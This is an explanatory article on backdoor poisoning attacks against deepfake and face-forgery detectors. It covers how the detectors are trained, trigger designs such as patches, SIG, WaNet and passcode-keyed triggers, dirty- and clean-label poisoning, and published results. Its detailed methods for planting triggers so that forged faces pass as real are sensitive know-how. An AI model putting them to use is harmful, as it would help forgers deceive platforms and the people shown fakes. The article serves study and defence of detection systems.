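# Backdoor poisoning of deepfake and face-forgery detectors

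## How face-forgery detectors are trained

A face-forgery detector is a trained classifier that labels a face image or video real or fake. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) point out in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that forensic experts can examine one important video by hand, but not the hundreds of thousands that people upload every day. Automatic detectors handle that volume. Developers train a detector by showing a neural network many thousands of labelled faces, rather than by writing its decision rules themselves. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights until its outputs agree with the labels.

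Backdoor poisoning exploits this dependence on examples. An attacker who can alter part of the training data can make the finished detector label a fake as real whenever it contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. The detector still works normally on ordinary faces. How easily the attack works depends on what data the developer uses for training and who supplied it. Detectors trained on fakes made by other people are easier to poison than those whose developers make their own fakes from real photographs.

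### The kinds of forged face

Dang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Detection of Digital Face Manipulation*, sort digital forgeries into four categories.

- **Whole-face synthesis** produces a portrait of a person who does not exist. The usual tool is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that learns by competing with a second network that tries to spot its output. StyleGAN and PGGAN are examples.
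- **Identity swap** replaces one person's face in a picture or video with another's.
- **Attribute editing** changes a feature such as age, hair or glasses. The phone app FaceApp sells this as a set of filters.
- **Expression transfer**, or reenactment, keeps the person's identity and imposes someone else's facial movements. Face2Face does so in real time with an ordinary camera.

Detection depends a good deal on whether the forger pastes a new face region into an existing image. Identity swaps and expression transfers normally end with software blending the new region into the original frame. Unlike a wholly synthetic portrait, the result has a seam, often invisible to the eye, where two images with different noise and compression histories meet.

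### From a video frame to a verdict

Detectors usually work in two stages. Software first finds the face and crops the image around it, and a classifier then scores the crop. In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of cropping. Their best classifier was Xception, a general-purpose convolutional network (one that passes small learned filters across an image). On lightly compressed video, it reached 97.53% accuracy with face crops and 80.59% with whole frames. Heavy compression, which removes fine traces of forgery, reduced accuracy on face crops to 85.49%. In the same kind of test, 143 people, mostly computer science students, were about 71% accurate on lightly compressed images and 61% on heavily compressed ones.

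To score a video, the developer has to combine the scores of many frames. Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, sample 32 frames, take the highest score when a frame shows several faces, and average the frame scores.

The score is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means "more likely fake". To turn it into a verdict the operator picks a threshold and treats everything above it as fake. Suppose a detector gives three real faces the scores 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and three fakes the scores 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90. The outcome depends on the threshold:

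| Threshold | Real faces wrongly flagged | Fakes caught | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 83% |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image. Here there are nine pairs of one fake and one real face, and the fake has the higher score in eight of them (the exception is the fake at 0.40 paired with the real face at 0.60), so the AUC is 8/9, or 89%. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy, unlike AUC, also depends on the proportion of fakes in the test set. If four in five images are fake, a detector that flags every image has an accuracy of 80% but an AUC of 50%.

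A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold an operator would use. A platform that checks a million genuine photographs a day and tolerates a 0.01% false-alarm rate wrongly flags 100 of them. At that false-alarm rate, Dang and colleagues' Xception detector caught 77.42% of fakes, although its AUC was 99.61%. VGG16, an older and shallower network, caught none, although its AUC was 96.95%.

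### Learning from supplied fakes

A deepfake-artifact detector learns from real faces and from fakes that come with the dataset. The standard example is Xception, as Rössler and colleagues used it. They started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and replaced the network's last layer with a two-output layer. They trained the new layer alone first, then the whole network.

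Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoned Forgery Face*, one of the main studies of backdoors in these detectors, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$L = \frac{1}{N^r}\sum_{i=1}^{N^r}\ell\big(f(x_i),\text{real}\big)+\frac{1}{N^f}\sum_{j=1}^{N^f}\ell\big(f(x_j),\text{fake}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the detector, and $N^r$ and $N^f$ are the numbers of real and fake training images. The function $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%, so confident mistakes have the strongest effect on training.

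The loss formula has no term specific to forgery, so any pattern that separates real images from fake ones lowers the loss. The easiest such pattern is often a quirk of one forging program. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) reports that Xception, trained on one identity-swap program, DeepFakes, had an AUC of 99.38% on new fakes from that program. On fakes from another swapping program, FaceSwap, its AUC was 49.13%, no better than chance. A backdoor works for the same reason, because learning a trigger that reliably accompanies the label "real" also lowers the loss.

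### Making fakes out of real faces

Blending-artifact detectors avoid the quirks of particular programs by looking for the seam. Their developers supply only real faces, and the training software blends these into fakes as it goes along. The loss becomes

$$L = \frac{1}{N^r}\sum_{i=1}^{N^r}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),\text{real}\big)+\ell\big(f(T(x_i,x_i')),\text{fake}\big)\Big]$$

where $T$ blends the faces $x_i$ and $x_i'$. The second term no longer draws on a stock of fakes. Each fake descends from real photographs in the dataset, so whatever an attacker has hidden in those photographs can reappear in the fake under the opposite label, which is the source of the attacker's difficulty.

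Face X-ray was the first of the two blending-artifact detectors that figure in the attacks. For each real photograph its training software searches for another real face with a similar arrangement of landmarks (the corners of the eyes, the outline of the jaw and so on). It draws a mask around the face, distorts and blurs the mask for variety, matches the colours, and computes

$$I = M\odot I_F+(1-M)\odot I_B$$

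The mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result shows the inserted face $I_F$ where $M$ is 1, the background photograph $I_B$ where $M$ is 0, and a mix of the two where $M$ is in between.

The network learns to predict both the image's label and a map of the seam between the two blended images. The correct map, called the "face X-ray", has the value $4M(1-M)$ at each pixel, where $M$ is the fraction of the pixel that comes from one of the images. This value is 1 where the two images mix equally and 0 where only one is present, so a real photograph has an entirely black X-ray. The loss is $\lambda L_b+L_c$, where $L_b$ is the cross-entropy for the map and $L_c$ is the cross-entropy for the label. The developers set $\lambda$ to 100, which puts most of the weight on finding the seam.

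The self-blended images (SBI) method makes each fake from a single photograph. Shiohara and Yamasaki copy a real face twice and randomly alter the colour, brightness or sharpness of one copy. They resize and shift the copy that will supply the inserted face, then blend the two through a deformed mask. The result shows the same person with slight mismatches along an invisible border. They use the background copy, with any colour changes, as the matching real example so that the network cannot simply learn that altered colours mean fake. They can then train the network with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

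Both methods generalise much better than Xception did. Face X-ray, trained only on blended real faces, had AUCs between 98.13% and 99.17% on the four forging programs in FaceForensics++, none of which were used in its training. Most of the gain seems to come from the training images and less from the seam-drawing, since Xception reached 95.85% on the whole dataset when trained on the same blended images, against 76.34% when trained on DeepFakes alone. SBI reached 93.18% on Celeb-DF, a set of better-made swaps, but only 72.42% on the DFDC test set, which contains many degraded videos.

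SBI is weakest on wholly synthetic faces, as expected, because it looks for seams and these faces have none. Its AUC on StyleGAN portraits was 69.11%. Dang and colleagues' best detector, which was trained on data that included StyleGAN and PGGAN portraits, had an AUC of 100.00% on such images. A developer who expects synthetic portraits therefore has a good reason to use supplied fakes, even though they may be poisoned.

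### Where the training material comes from

Few developers can make enough fakes themselves, because the common face-swapping programs need a separate model for each pair of people, and training one takes about a day on a graphics processor. Dolhansky and colleagues at Facebook calculated that covering every pair among 857 people would take almost 1,000 processor-years. They trained models for 6,683 pairs instead, which still took 18 processor-years. Rössler and colleagues found that detectors trained on more images were more accurate, especially on low-quality video. It therefore makes sense for almost all other developers to download an existing dataset.

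Four datasets recur in the attack literature. The figures for Celeb-DF come from Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Celeb-DF*.

| Dataset | Supplier | Real material | Fakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceForensics++ | Universities in Munich, Naples and Erlangen-Nuremberg | 1,000 YouTube videos | 4,000 videos from four programs (three in the first edition) |
| Celeb-DF | University at Albany and University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | 590 YouTube clips of 59 celebrities | 5,639 identity swaps |
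| DFDC | Facebook | Footage of 3,426 paid actors | 104,500 videos |
| DFFD | Michigan State University | 58,703 images | 240,336 images of all four kinds |

A dataset's supplier is only the last of several parties to handle its images. Dang and colleagues took DFFD's real faces from two existing photograph collections and from FaceForensics++, whose own videos came from YouTube. For the fakes, they reused FaceForensics++, downloaded swapped videos from a public website, ran photographs through FaceApp, and generated portraits with GANs that others had trained. A developer who trains on DFFD relies on all of these parties, most of whom had no dealings with the developer and no reason to check for poisoned images.

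According to Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?*, some developers also gather images from the open internet or hand the training to an outside platform.

The two training schemes need different data from these suppliers. A deepfake-artifact detector needs real faces, fakes and correct labels for both. A blending-artifact detector needs only real faces, and it doesn't need the dataset's labels because those faces all belong to one class. Shiohara and Yamasaki even used self-made fakes to choose their final model. An attacker can therefore reach such a detector through its data by contributing real photographs, but not by contributing only fakes. Both schemes also rely on outside software. SBI used a ready-made face detector and landmark finder, and a network with ImageNet weights.

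### The attacked detectors and their successors

Liang and colleagues attacked three detectors, Xception, SBI and Face X-ray. They retrained all three on lightly compressed FaceForensics++ videos, and before any poisoning the AUCs on that dataset were 85.10%, 92.32% and 78.90% respectively. These figures are lower than those the detectors' inventors published, partly because compression hides seams. Face X-ray's developers reported that its AUC fell to 87.35% on lightly compressed video. The effect of a backdoor has to be judged against these lower baselines.

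Many newer detectors start from a large pretrained image encoder, a network that has learned to summarise images from a large and varied collection. A common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Developers keep most of the encoder fixed and train a small classifier, or a few added layers, on labelled real and fake faces. They hope that the encoder's broad features will depend less on the quirks of any one generator. These detectors still learn from labelled faces, but that alone doesn't show whether the published attacks would work on them.

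Testing has also broadened. The original Celeb-DF contains swaps from only one method, too few to judge how well a detector handles unfamiliar forgeries. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) extends it to 22 methods, including some that produce talking-face videos, and compares 24 detectors, five of them released after 2024. The AUCs of Xception, Face X-ray and SBI are weak evidence of how encoder-based detectors would perform on such a test, but they show that a detector's score on familiar fakes is a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

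In commercial identity checks, the face-forgery detector is only one of several layers. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* distinguishes it from liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera, and from injection-attack detection, which looks for video that someone has inserted into the data stream after the camera.

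## What a backdoor is and how it differs from other failures

On images without the trigger, a backdoored detector performs about as well as one trained on clean data. It gives images with the trigger the label that the attacker chose, whatever else they contain. For face-forgery detectors, that label is normally "real".

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put this formally. Let $f$ be an honestly trained classifier, $f_b$ the backdoored one, and $a^*$ the lowest accuracy that the user will accept on a private set of test images $D$. Let $P(x)$ equal 1 when the image $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $l(x)$ be the attacker's label. Then

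$$\mathrm{Acc}(f_b, D)\ge a^* \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_b(x)=l(x)\ne f(x)\ \text{ whenever } P(x)=1$$

For a detector, the condition on triggered images matters only for fakes, since a detector without a backdoor already labels real faces as real. The condition is also too strict to hold for every image. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) requires only that triggered images receive the attacker's label with high probability, for example above 90%. That probability is the attack success rate (ASR).

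The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for such attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Its latest edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines a "backdoor pattern", here called a trigger, as a transformation or insertion that brings out the attacker's chosen behaviour in a poisoned model. A trigger can therefore be a slight distortion of the whole picture as well as a sticker in one corner. The glossary entry for "trojan", a near-synonym of "backdoor", adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use. If one in ten ordinary fakes contained the trigger, the detector would miss those too, and its developers would probably notice.

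### What the attacker controls

In the usual threat model, the attacker can alter only a small part of the training data. The developer chooses the architecture, writes the training code and runs it. Some attackers can mislabel the poisoned images (a dirty-label attack), while others must leave the true labels in place (a clean-label attack).

The attacker also has to add the trigger to each fake that is meant to pass. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test inputs. Controlling the test inputs poses little difficulty for a forger, who can edit the fake before uploading it.

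Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can succeed without having seen the victim's model or its training data. They poisoned face-recognition systems, which identify the person in a photograph, and achieved an ASR above 90% with only about 50 poisoned images alongside some 600,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of less than 0.01%. This figure does not carry over directly to forgery detectors. Face recognition has a separate label for each person, so 50 images can be a substantial share of the training examples for one label, whereas a forgery detector divides its whole dataset between two labels.

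Gu and colleagues assumed a much more powerful attacker, a firm that trains the network for the customer. The firm can change the training settings or edit the finished weights, as long as the network has the architecture the customer ordered and passes the customer's accuracy test. Gu and colleagues also studied an attacker who publishes a backdoored network for others to download and retrain. Their backdoored classifier of US road signs, retrained on clean Swedish signs, was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, so the backdoor had weakened but survived. Most detectors start from downloaded weights, so they are exposed to this attack too, although the usual threat model does not include it.

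### How training creates a backdoor

The following example is invented. Suppose that a detector measures only two things in an image. One is the strength of forgery traces, $s$, which is 0 for an untouched photograph and 1 for a typical fake. The other is $t$, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. If $p$ is the probability that the detector gives to "real", its log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=2-4s+6t$$

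| Image | $s$ | $t$ | Log-odds of "real" | Probability of "real" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real face | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Fake | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Fake with trigger | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 |

The detector can still find forgery traces. They lower the triggered fake's score by 4 points, but the trigger raises it by 6.

To see where the 6 comes from, call the weight on the trigger $w$, start it at 0, and hold the other two numbers fixed. For one training image, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w$ is

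$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=(p-y)\,t$$

where $y$ is 1 if the label is "real" and 0 if it is "fake". Images without the trigger have $t=0$ and so have no influence on $w$. A triggered image labelled "real" contributes $p-1$, which is always negative, so training raises $w$ to reduce the loss. The effect shrinks as $p$ approaches 1 but never changes direction. A small number of poisoned images can therefore produce a large weight, because no other images in the dataset pull it back.

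The detector learns no backdoor, however, if the trigger appears equally often on real faces and on correctly labelled fakes. At the start, each triggered real face pushes $w$ up with a force of 0.12 and each triggered fake pushes it down with the same force, so $w$ stays at 0. The attacker therefore needs the trigger to occur only, or almost only, under the label "real".

The formula also shows that poison images are most effective when the detector would otherwise predict a different label from the one they carry, because the push is then strongest. The detector initially gives a triggered fake falsely labelled "real" a 0.12 probability of being real, so the image pushes with a force of 0.88, about seven times the force of a triggered real face.

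Poisoning too many images can defeat the attacker's purpose. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) explains that the trigger should be sufficient for the network to choose the target label, but not necessary. If most examples of the target class contain the trigger, the network may rely on it instead of the features that distinguish the class. Its accuracy on ordinary images then falls, which reveals the attack.

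Clean test images cannot reveal the backdoor in this example because they all have $t=0$. The term $6t$ is then zero, and every score is the same as it would be with $w=0$. The detector's accuracy and AUC are therefore also unchanged, however large the clean test set is.

A real network has no ready-made input $t$. It has to learn to recognise the trigger with the same weights it uses for everything else, which could make it less accurate on clean images. Gu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training 90 backdoored classifiers, one for every pair of original digit and false digit, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. On clean images, the classifiers' error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and some were slightly lower. On triggered images, they failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the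 time.

In digit classifiers trained with a related attack, some first-layer filters seemed to be dedicated to the trigger. No such filters were apparent in the road-sign classifier, but three groups of neurons near its output were active only when the trigger was present. The single term $6t$ is therefore a reasonable simplification of what these networks learned.

### Other ways in which a detector can fail

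A fake that passes as real is not in itself evidence of a backdoor. In *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, Cao and Gong (2021) measured several kinds of failure on similar detectors, which makes the failures easier to compare. They trained an Xception detector on each of six collections of faces. Four collections each contained fakes from a different FaceForensics++ program, one came from DFDC, and the last, called ALL, combined a random quarter of each of the other five. On new images from the collection it was trained on, each detector was between 94% and 99% accurate.

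An adversarial example is an input altered at test time to fool a model whose training was not tampered with. The attacker usually has to work out the alteration from knowledge of the model, or by submitting many images and observing the outputs. A backdoor attacker chooses the pattern in advance and makes the detector learn it. The clearest way to tell the two apart is to add the pattern to images and run them through a detector trained on clean data, where an adversarial pattern may still work but a backdoor trigger should have no effect. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solves the problem of adversarial examples, because classifiers are designed to recognise properties of an image and act on them.

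Cao and Gong tested a crude change of this kind against the software that finds the face before the detector scores it. They added random Gaussian noise to every pixel of the video frames and ran Dlib, a widely used open-source face finder. At a noise level (standard deviation) of 0.2, Dlib found no face in 62% of DFDC frames and about 10% of FaceForensics++ frames. At 0.4, it failed on nearly all DFDC frames and about 85% of FaceForensics++ frames. The true failure rates may be higher, since Cao and Gong counted any region that Dlib returned as a success, even if it was not the face. They considered the noise barely visible even at 0.4, but they judged this by eye. A missing face is different from a verdict of "real", and an operator could send such images to a human reviewer.

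**Unfamiliar forgeries.** Cao and Gong also found Xception weak on forging programs outside its training data. They tested each of the four single-program detectors on fakes from the other three programs, for twelve combinations in total. The detectors caught 7% of the fakes or fewer in eleven combinations and 24% in the twelfth. They called almost everything real, including at least 97% of the real faces, so their overall accuracy was between 51% and 61%.

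Training on more varied fakes didn't help. A detector trained on fakes from Face2Face, NeuralTextures and DeepFakes together caught only 2% of FaceSwap's fakes, compared with 3% for one trained on Face2Face alone. This failure resembles a backdoor in that a whole class of fakes passes as real while the standard test results are excellent. It differs in that nobody planted the weakness, and it affects every fake from the unfamiliar program. A test set with fakes from more programs would expose it, but would not expose a backdoor unless some of the images happened to contain the trigger.

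**Some poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy.** Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning because it aims to make the model useless to everyone. They say developers can usually detect it by monitoring measures such as accuracy and AUC. Cao and Gong tried the simplest version on the ALL collection by swapping the labels of randomly chosen faces. The detector's accuracy fell by 4 percentage points when about a quarter of the labels were wrong and by 7 points when 37.5% were wrong. It failed completely, calling every face real, only when half the labels were wrong. Random label errors contradict one another, so the network can still learn from the correct labels as long as they are clearly in the majority.

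Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answer on a few inputs selected in advance. An attacker could use it to get a particular video past a detector, but would have to choose the video before training. A backdoor also works on fakes made after training.

For comparison, Cao and Gong planted a backdoor in a detector trained on the same ALL collection. They chose training faces at random, put a small chessboard grid in the bottom right corner of each, and labelled them all "real". The grid was visible but covered only 0.1% of the image. The collection was almost evenly divided between real and fake faces, so about half of the chosen faces must have been fakes, making this largely a dirty-label attack. When 5% of the training faces were poisoned, the detector classified every test face with the grid as real, including the fakes. A detector trained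 without poisoned images classified faces with the grid almost perfectly, which confirms that the errors came from the poisoning and not from the grid alone.

Swapping the labels on 25% of the data did little harm, but adding a consistent pattern to 5% of it gave the attacker complete control over triggered images. However, Cao and Gong tested the poisoned detector only on faces with the grid, so they did not show that it still worked normally on other faces. They also added the grid after cropping. A real attacker would have to place it in the original picture, where it might not survive cropping, resizing and compression. And 5% of this collection is about 47,000 images, which is a lot for an outsider to contribute, although Cao and Gong suggest that someone could do it through social media accounts if a developer collected training faces from users.

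### General-purpose triggers from 2017 to 2021

Researchers first developed triggers for digits, road signs and face recognition, and later applied them to forgery detectors. The earliest triggers were visible patches. Gu and colleagues put bright pixels on digits and sticky-note-sized images on road signs. Their classifiers labelled more than 90% of patched stop signs as speed-limit signs. The attack also worked outside the dataset, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

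Patches are easy to see, so later work made triggers fainter or spread them over the whole image. In 2017, Chen and colleagues introduced the Blended attack, which faintly overlays a pattern on the image. They also used physical objects as triggers, including reading glasses that caused the system to identify different wearers as the same person.

In 2019, Barni and colleagues introduced the trigger now known as SIG, a pattern of faint vertical stripes. They add to each pixel in column $j$ the value

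$$v(i,j)=\Delta\sin(2\pi jf/m)$$

where $i$ is the row, $m$ is the number of columns, $f$ is the number of waves across the image, and $\Delta$ is their strength. They had begun with a gradual change in brightness from left to right, which the network could easily detect against the plain background of handwritten digits. On road signs it was lost among the colours and textures, so they changed to stripes. A trigger can therefore be too faint for the network as well as for the human eye, and how faint is too faint depends on the images around it.

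Because SIG is a clean-label attack, it needs more poisoned images. In the digit experiments, the success rate fell quickly when the attackers poisoned less than 20% of the target class (about 2% of the whole training set). They could partly make up for this by using a stronger trigger at test time than in training. With 40% of the 9s poisoned, doubling the trigger's strength raised the success rate from 91% to 99%.

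The label-consistent attack, also from 2019, keeps the true labels too but makes the poisoned images harder to classify. *UltraClean* (2023) describes one version that uses a GAN to move an image partway towards a different class before adding the trigger. The ordinary features are then less useful for classification, so the network relies more on the trigger. The same effect appeared in the invented example, where the push on $w$ was strongest for images that the detector would otherwise get wrong.

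Two attacks from 2021 moved away from fixed, visible patterns. WaNet warps the image very slightly instead of adding a pattern. ISSBA uses a neural network to hide a short message in each image as faint noise. The noise depends on the image, so no two poisoned images have quite the same trigger. This makes the trigger harder to find by looking for a pattern that many images share.

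## Changed labels, unchanged labels and passcode triggers

A face-forgery detector has only two labels, so an attacker who marks a training image with a trigger has four options.

| Marked image | Its label in the dataset | Kind of attack | Effect on the finished detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake | Real | Dirty-label | Passes fakes that carry the trigger |
| Real | Real | Clean-label | Passes fakes that carry the trigger |
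| Real | Fake | Dirty-label | Rejects genuine faces that carry the trigger |
| Fake | Fake | Clean-label | Rejects genuine faces that carry the trigger |

To poison a detector, a forger needs training images that carry the trigger and the label "real". In a dirty-label attack, these are fakes with a false label. In a clean-label attack, they are genuine faces, which already have the label that the forger wants for later fakes, so no label has to change. The forger adds the trigger to genuine photographs before training and to fakes afterwards. Barni and colleagues point out that an attacker who adds the trigger only to images of the target class can later use it on images of any other class. The forger therefore doesn't need to have any fakes, or even to have chosen a forging program, when poisoning the data.

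An attacker must control the labels to mislabel fakes, as a dataset's supplier does. Someone who only contributes photographs can carry out a clean-label attack if the developer correctly labels them as real.

*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) applies the same idea to liveness checks. The attacker embeds features of one chosen face in some of the live faces in the training set and replaces the originals with the altered images. The trained model accepts a spoof as live only when it shows the chosen face. Each class still has the same number of images, so counting them doesn't reveal the poisoning.

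### Why correct labels weaken the attack

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested how much less effective a backdoor attack is when the labels stay correct. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as birds, frogs and cars. With false labels, 75 marked images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough for a very effective attack. When they instead marked only images of the target class and kept the correct labels, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes, even with a quarter of the class (1,250 images) marked. The network could already classify these images from their content, so training did little to make it rely on the trigger.

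The invented detector from the previous section shows how large the difference can be. The table gives the force, $1-p$, with which each marked image labelled "real" pushes up the trigger's weight $w$ as training proceeds.

| Current weight $w$ | Push from a marked real face | Push from a marked fake with the label "real" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.12 |

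A triggered fake has an even chance of passing when $w$ reaches 2. By then the real faces barely increase $w$, while each mislabelled fake still increases it about 28 times as much. A clean-label attacker therefore needs many more images. Barni and colleagues found that their own clean-label attack weakened quickly when they poisoned less than 20% of the target class, but they cite 1% to 4% as sufficient when the labels are false.

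A percentage of one class is easy to confuse with a percentage of the whole dataset. Ten per cent of one class is 1% of CIFAR-10, but 5% of a dataset with equal numbers of real and fake faces.

Turner and colleagues' remedy was the label-consistent attack, which makes the marked images harder to classify. Their more effective method altered each image slightly so that a separately trained classifier would misclassify it, then added the trigger and kept the true label. In the invented detector, an alteration that raises a real face's forgery traces from $s=0$ to $s=1$ gives it an initial push of 0.88, as much as a mislabelled fake. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, altering only 75 images in this way raised the ASR above 50% for half of the classes. They also measured the network's loss on the altered images without the trigger. It stayed high throughout training, which confirms that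 the network was relying on the trigger.

A little random noise also strengthened the attack, but heavy noise weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that heavy noise removes any image content that conflicts with the label, so the network can fit the training data with only a weak link between trigger and label. That link is too weak to override the clear content of a test image.

The trigger's position also mattered. Developers commonly crop and flip training images at random, which made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but a trigger repeated in all four corners still worked. The two attacks on forgery detectors described below avoid this problem by using patterns that cover the whole image.

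Attackers accept these difficulties because false labels can expose the attack. Anyone can see that a frog labelled "bird" is mislabelled. Yuan, Dong and Li (2025), in *Where the Devil Hides*, argue that false labels are harder to notice in a deepfake dataset because people struggle to tell good fakes from genuine faces. The volunteers' modest accuracy in the FaceForensics++ study supports their argument.

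Software may still pick out the mislabelled fakes, although a clean-label attack has no false labels to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a 50,000-image training set by how badly each label fitted. About 20 of the set's 100 falsely labelled poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

### Bad-Deepfake

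*Real is not True* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents Bad-Deepfake as the first backdoor attack on deepfake detection, although Cao and Gong had planted a backdoor in such a detector in 2021. Bad-Deepfake differs from their simple attack in its trigger design and its method for choosing which images to poison.

The trigger exploits weaknesses that detectors already have. In slightly simplified notation, it is the pattern

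$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 2/255}\ \sum_{x\in D}\ell\big(f(A(x+\delta)),\text{real}\big)$$

where $f$ is a detector trained on clean data, $D$ is the set of training images, and $A$ is a random crop or flip. The bound under the minimum means that no pixel changes by more than 2 of its 255 brightness steps. Within that limit, $\delta^*$ is the pattern that does most to make an honest detector call images real. Sun and colleagues took the idea from research on the fine, high-frequency detail that detectors rely on, but the formula itself has no term for frequency.

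In the invented detector, such a pattern starts with a weight above zero. Suppose that training on clean data already gives it $w=1.5$. The detector then assigns a triggered fake a 38% probability of being real, and poisoning has to add only another 0.5 to $w$ to raise this to 50%. Sun and colleagues argue for the design because this is easier than building the whole weight from zero.

To choose the images, they poison a random batch and train a detector on the dataset. They record how often the detector "forgets" each poisoned image, meaning that it misclassifies an image it had previously classified correctly. They keep the most often forgotten images, which earlier research had suggested contribute most to a backdoor, then replace the rest with a new random selection and repeat. Each round involves training a detector on the full dataset, so the method suits a supplier better than an outsider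 who contributes a few photographs. Choosing images this way raised the ASR by about 2 to 5 percentage points over a random choice in the dirty-label tests.

In their abstract, Sun and colleagues claim a 100% ASR against "extensively employed deepfake detectors", but they tested only one detector, SE-ResNeXt, a general-purpose image classifier, on one dataset, FaceForensics++. They extracted about 25,000 real and 25,000 fake faces and set aside 2,500 at random for testing. Because they split the data by image rather than by video, frames from the same video could end up in both the training and test sets. This can make a detector look more accurate than it would be on new videos, which weakens their finding that benign accuracy matched that of a clean detector.

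Sun and colleagues poisoned 0.5% to 2% of the training set in the dirty-label tests and 5% to 20% in the clean-label tests. Half of the images were real, so the clean-label range corresponds to 10% to 40% of the real faces, or roughly 2,400 to 9,500 photographs. The researchers show the attack success rate at each poisoning level only in charts, and they don't state at which level, or with which kind of labels, it reached 100%.

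A more serious problem is that Sun and colleagues give no ASR for the trigger on a cleanly trained detector. The trigger is by design an adversarial perturbation and may work without any poisoning, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 100% is due to poisoning.

The clean-label results need particular caution. The trigger makes marked real faces look even more real, so by Turner and colleagues' reasoning the detector should learn little from them. Bad-Deepfake still did much better in these tests than the Blended attack, whose overlay was about equally faint. Some of that advantage may come from the pattern's direct effect on the test images.

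### A trigger with a passcode

Yuan and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach in their clean-label attack, where the trigger makes the marked faces harder to classify. They assume the attacker is a dataset supplier who poisons the data and then sells triggers to forgers. They also make the trigger depend on a secret passcode and on the image that carries it, because anyone who discovered a fixed pattern could copy it or use it to test detectors for the backdoor.

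A generator network $G$ takes a face $x$ and a passcode $p$, a string of 100 binary digits, and produces a faint pattern $\delta=G(x,p)$. The attacker adds this pattern to the face. A second network, the decoder, tries to read the passcode back from the marked face. The generator learns by minimising a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L=\lambda_{dis}L_{dis}+\lambda_{rec}L_{rec}+\lambda_{sup}L_{sup}$$

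- $L_{dis}$ measures the difference between the original and the marked face, which keeps the pattern faint.
- $L_{rec}$ measures the decoder's error in recovering the passcode, so different passcodes have to leave different traces.
- $L_{sup}$ applies only to clean-label attacks. It measures how far an already trained detector $F$ is from giving the marked face the opposite of its true label.

Yuan and colleagues describe $L_{sup}$ as suppressing the evidence of forgery, giving the example of a marked fake that $F$ should classify as real. In their clean-label experiment, however, they marked real faces. The opposite label for a real face is "fake", so the formula favours patterns that make the face look forged. This has the same effect as Turner and colleagues' alterations. The detector trains on faces that look fake but are correctly labelled "real", so the trigger becomes the most reliable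 clue to that label.

The generator also leaves a fingerprint in every pattern, whatever the passcode. If the detector learned this fingerprint, any passcode would activate the backdoor. To prevent this in the clean-label attack, Yuan and colleagues mark half of the fakes with ten other passcodes and keep those images labelled "fake". In the training data, the fingerprint then appears mostly on fakes, and the correct passcode only on real faces.

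They tested the attack on four general-purpose networks and four specialised forgery detectors (F3Net, SRM, NPR and FG). All eight were trained on supplied fakes, and none was a blending-artifact detector. The data were 10,000 real faces from FaceForensics++ and 10,000 fakes from one program, DeepFakes. The table shows the clean-label results in per cent.

| Detector | Benign accuracy | ASR, correct passcode | ASR, wrong passcode used in training | ASR, new wrong passcode | ASR, nearly correct passcode |
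| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet | 98.13 | 90.91 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.80 |
| EfficientNet | 98.89 | 96.46 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MobileNet | 96.34 | 95.81 | 0.00 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| DenseNet | 97.78 | 92.98 | 0.20 | 8.53 | 6.20 |
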